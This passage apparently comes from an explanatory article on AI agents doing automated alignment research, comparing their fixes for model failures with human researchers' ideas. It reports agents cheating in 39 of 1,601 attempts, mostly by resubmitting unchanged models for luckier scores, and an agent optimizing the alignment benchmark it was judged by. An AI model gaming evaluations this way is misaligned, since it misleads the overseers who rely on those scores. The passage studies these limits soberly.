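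On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, but the comparison favored the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection inflates the winning score, which is the winner's curse again. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

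A further trial used a much more capable model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 developed roughly 2,400 training examples that raised an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65 percent on Petri's alignment score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But here the agent was optimizing the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, so Chen and colleagues' success isn't isolated. Neither result shows that agents can handle failures that are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning, and they checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following.

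*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that when people can't easily judge alignment research, automated work may look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody catches. Its reviewers would then be in much the same position as raters judging an argument without its source. The agents also need a benchmark before they can start, so they could work on a model's failure to mention a missing file only after someone had noticed the omission and found a way to count it.
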